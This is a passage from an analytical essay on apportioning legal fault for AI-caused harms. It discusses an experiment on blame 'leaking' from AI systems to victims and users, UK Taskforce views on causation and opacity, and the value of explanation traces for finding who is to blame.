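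Among the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks for both accidents, 36% put some fault on the AI in at least one of them. Three who judged the leaked manuscript happened to give identical answers at first and then went different ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
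| Another participant, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The remaining participant, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If the manuscript's author had lost $100,000 and the law reduced the damages by the author's share of the fault, the author would receive $90,000 under the first of these revised answers and $75,000 under the last.

Nguyen and colleagues call this movement of blame "leakage" and measure it in two ways. The first assumes that the deployer should absorb all the blame originally given to the AI. By this measure, blame leaked to the victim or the user in 73% of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI. The second assumes only that everyone's original share should grow in proportion. By this measure, blame leaked in 27% of the 95 answers for which the calculation was possible. The lower figure is better evidence that people changed their minds, because the 73% includes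 people who kept the three parties' shares in the same ratio. Even the 27% may include some ordinary inconsistency, since the researchers had no comparison group that answered twice without learning anything new.

The experiment does not test Lima and colleagues' claim about explanations, because the researchers did not vary whether the system explained itself. It offers a little indirect evidence against one part of their reasoning. People who attributed more planning and self-control to the AI systems they used every day put only slightly more fault on the AI in the accidents, and the difference could be due to chance. But they were describing familiar chatbots, and people may see a system that justifies a harmful decision differently.

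Nguyen and colleagues asked participants whether each party had contributed to the harm, had an obligation to prevent it, and was able to prevent it. They then compared pairs of parties that a participant regarded as unintentional causes. In 84% of the pairs, the party with more of the other two features, obligation and ability, received at least as much fault as the other party, compared with the 58% expected if the shares of fault were shuffled at random. So the participants distinguished between causes by considering what each party should and could have done.

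They agreed much less about the size of each party's share. When two parties had the same combination of features, their shares were within ten percentage points of each other in only 37% of pairs, compared with 27% by chance. Jurors might therefore agree on what caused the harm, what duties each party had and who could have prevented it, and still disagree widely about percentages.

Money had a small effect on those percentages. Some participants in the final round learned a rule with a sharp threshold, such as one that denies a victim any compensation at 50% fault. Ten of the 258 answers under such rules crossed the threshold, compared with three of 131 in the comparison group. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before. Another raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51%, assuming that the deployer had promised to keep the manuscript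 safe, although the researchers had never mentioned such a promise.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that American states should apply joint and several liability to those who carelessly deploy or use generative AI, so that victims can collect from the company when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay. They acknowledge that this does not help a victim who is assigned the machine's share of the blame. Their participants answered alone and online, without hearing lawyers or deliberating, so real juries may behave differently. The scenarios did not separate the developer from the deployer, so the study cannot show how jurors would divide fault between our vendor and our lender.

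### Proving a case without an explanation

Courts can also hold somebody liable when nobody can explain what the system did. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce accepts that the reasoning between an AI system's input and output may be impossible to recover afterwards, as Enyo Law notes. But it considers this difficulty no more severe than those courts already face without AI, according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026).

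One of its answers is for expert witnesses to run the system again with different prompts or in different scenarios. Suppose a hospital changes the sensitivity setting on a diagnostic tool, and the tool misses a patient's tumour. An expert runs the same scan 100 times with each setting. The tool misses the tumour 90 times with the hospital's setting and 10 times with the one the developer recommended. Even if nobody understands how the tool reads a scan, the court could find that the recommended setting would probably have saved the patient, which is enough in a civil case.

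If nobody kept the scan, the experiment is impossible, and the Taskforce relies instead on *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a claim for hearing loss against an employer that had failed to measure the noise on its ships. The Court of Appeal held that when a defendant's own breach of duty makes a claim hard to prove, judges should read the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. The Taskforce's examples for AI, as Mandagere gives them, are a developer that should have made its application record certain inputs and a professional who should have written down why they relied on an output. A missing log may therefore count against whoever should have kept it, which gives companies a reason to keep good records.

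Another difficulty arises when several parties were careless but none was a but-for cause. English law may then accept that each made a "material contribution" to the damage. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) report the Taskforce's example in *New tech old law part 2*: two waste plants, one staffed by people and the other run by AI, negligently discharge equal amounts of waste into a river and together push the pollution over a threshold. But if neither discharge would have crossed the threshold alone, each plant was a but-for cause anyway.

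The doctrine matters more with three plants. Suppose each discharges 10 kg and it takes 15 kg to kill the fish. Any two plants are enough, so each can truthfully say that the fish would have died without its waste. But together they killed the fish, and under the doctrine each could be liable for its material contribution. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each plant a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because one other plant would have to stop discharging before the fish's survival depended on that plant.

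The Taskforce's most generous suggestion is that the opacity of AI might lead a court to take an approach similar to the one in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). The claimants had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after working for several employers who had exposed them to it. There was no scientific way to show which exposure had caused the disease, and the House of Lords held that it was enough to show that an employer's breach had materially increased the risk.

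Holding the hospital liable for raising the risk would be a large step. Suppose the expert found 90 misses with the hospital's setting and 60 with the recommended one. The hospital raised the risk, but the tool would probably have missed the tumour at the recommended setting too, so the patient would fail the ordinary but-for test. English courts have kept the *Fairchild* exception narrow, so the hospital could reasonably expect to win.

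A company also can't use a system's opacity to argue that the system's own decision broke the link between the company's carelessness and the harm. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce compares an autonomous system with a child, whose limited autonomy usually does not break the chain of causation even when the child acts deliberately. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce treats an adult criminal differently, noting that a knife manufacturer is not generally liable for a stabbing because the attacker's independent decision comes between the sale and the injury.

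Under these rules, a party is not liable merely for being a cause, because a negligence claim still requires a breach of duty. Strict product liability is unlikely to help most claimants in England, since the Taskforce expects pure software to fall outside it, according to Mills & Reeve. An explanation is therefore not enough to establish liability, and it is not always necessary. A patient may win without one if the hospital ignored the instructions or lost records it should have kept.

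### What a trace is still good for

A defender of explanation methods can accept all of this and still argue that a trace is the best protection against blaming the wrong people. Suppose the vendor's records show that it returned a score of 61, and somebody at the lender typed 46. The vendor did not cause the refusal and cannot be to blame for it, however bad its formula may be in other cases. Without the trace, the applicant might sue the vendor, or the lender might blame it. Although causing a harm does not prove blame, a party that contributed nothing to it has a very good defence.

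That defence covers only the harm. A marksman with blanks did not kill the prisoner, but he still fired at him believing the shot might kill him. Similarly, if the vendor ships a formula it expects to treat parents unfairly, a lucky typing error does not make its conduct acceptable.

Traces can also expose negligence if they include people's decisions as well as the model's calculations. Lima and colleagues recommend a framework by Cobbe and others for recording the whole process, from the decision to commission a system, through building, testing and using it, to any later investigation. Enyo Law lists similar evidence that lawyers should try to preserve, including audit logs and test documentation. A dated test report could show that the vendor's analyst saw parents' scores fall before the launch. The analyst's degree of blame would then depend on evidence of what the analyst knew at the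 time.

An explanation of the score contains no evidence about who is to blame, but it can help the applicant start looking for some. Once the applicant learns that months out of work lowered the score by 15 points, they can ask who decided to count parental leave and whether anyone checked the effect. An applicant who knows only that the application was rejected wouldn't know to ask either question.

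The defender's best point is that an explanation comes before the lender's next decision, even though it comes too late to change what the lender believed when it refused this applicant. If the lender now knows about the penalty and keeps both the formula and the cut-off, its degree of blame for refusing the next applicant with a year of leave is close to 1, compared with 0.1 for the first. The same goes for the vendor if the applicant's complaint reaches it. If the penalty causes 1,000 wrongful refusals a year, and an explanation of the first reaches both companies in January, neither could plead ignorance about most of the other 999.

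This reply depends on the explanation reaching somebody who can act on it. If a letter goes only to the applicant, the vendor learns nothing from it. The reply is also weaker for rare harms, such as a patient's death from an unusual combination of faults, because there may be no similar case to prevent.
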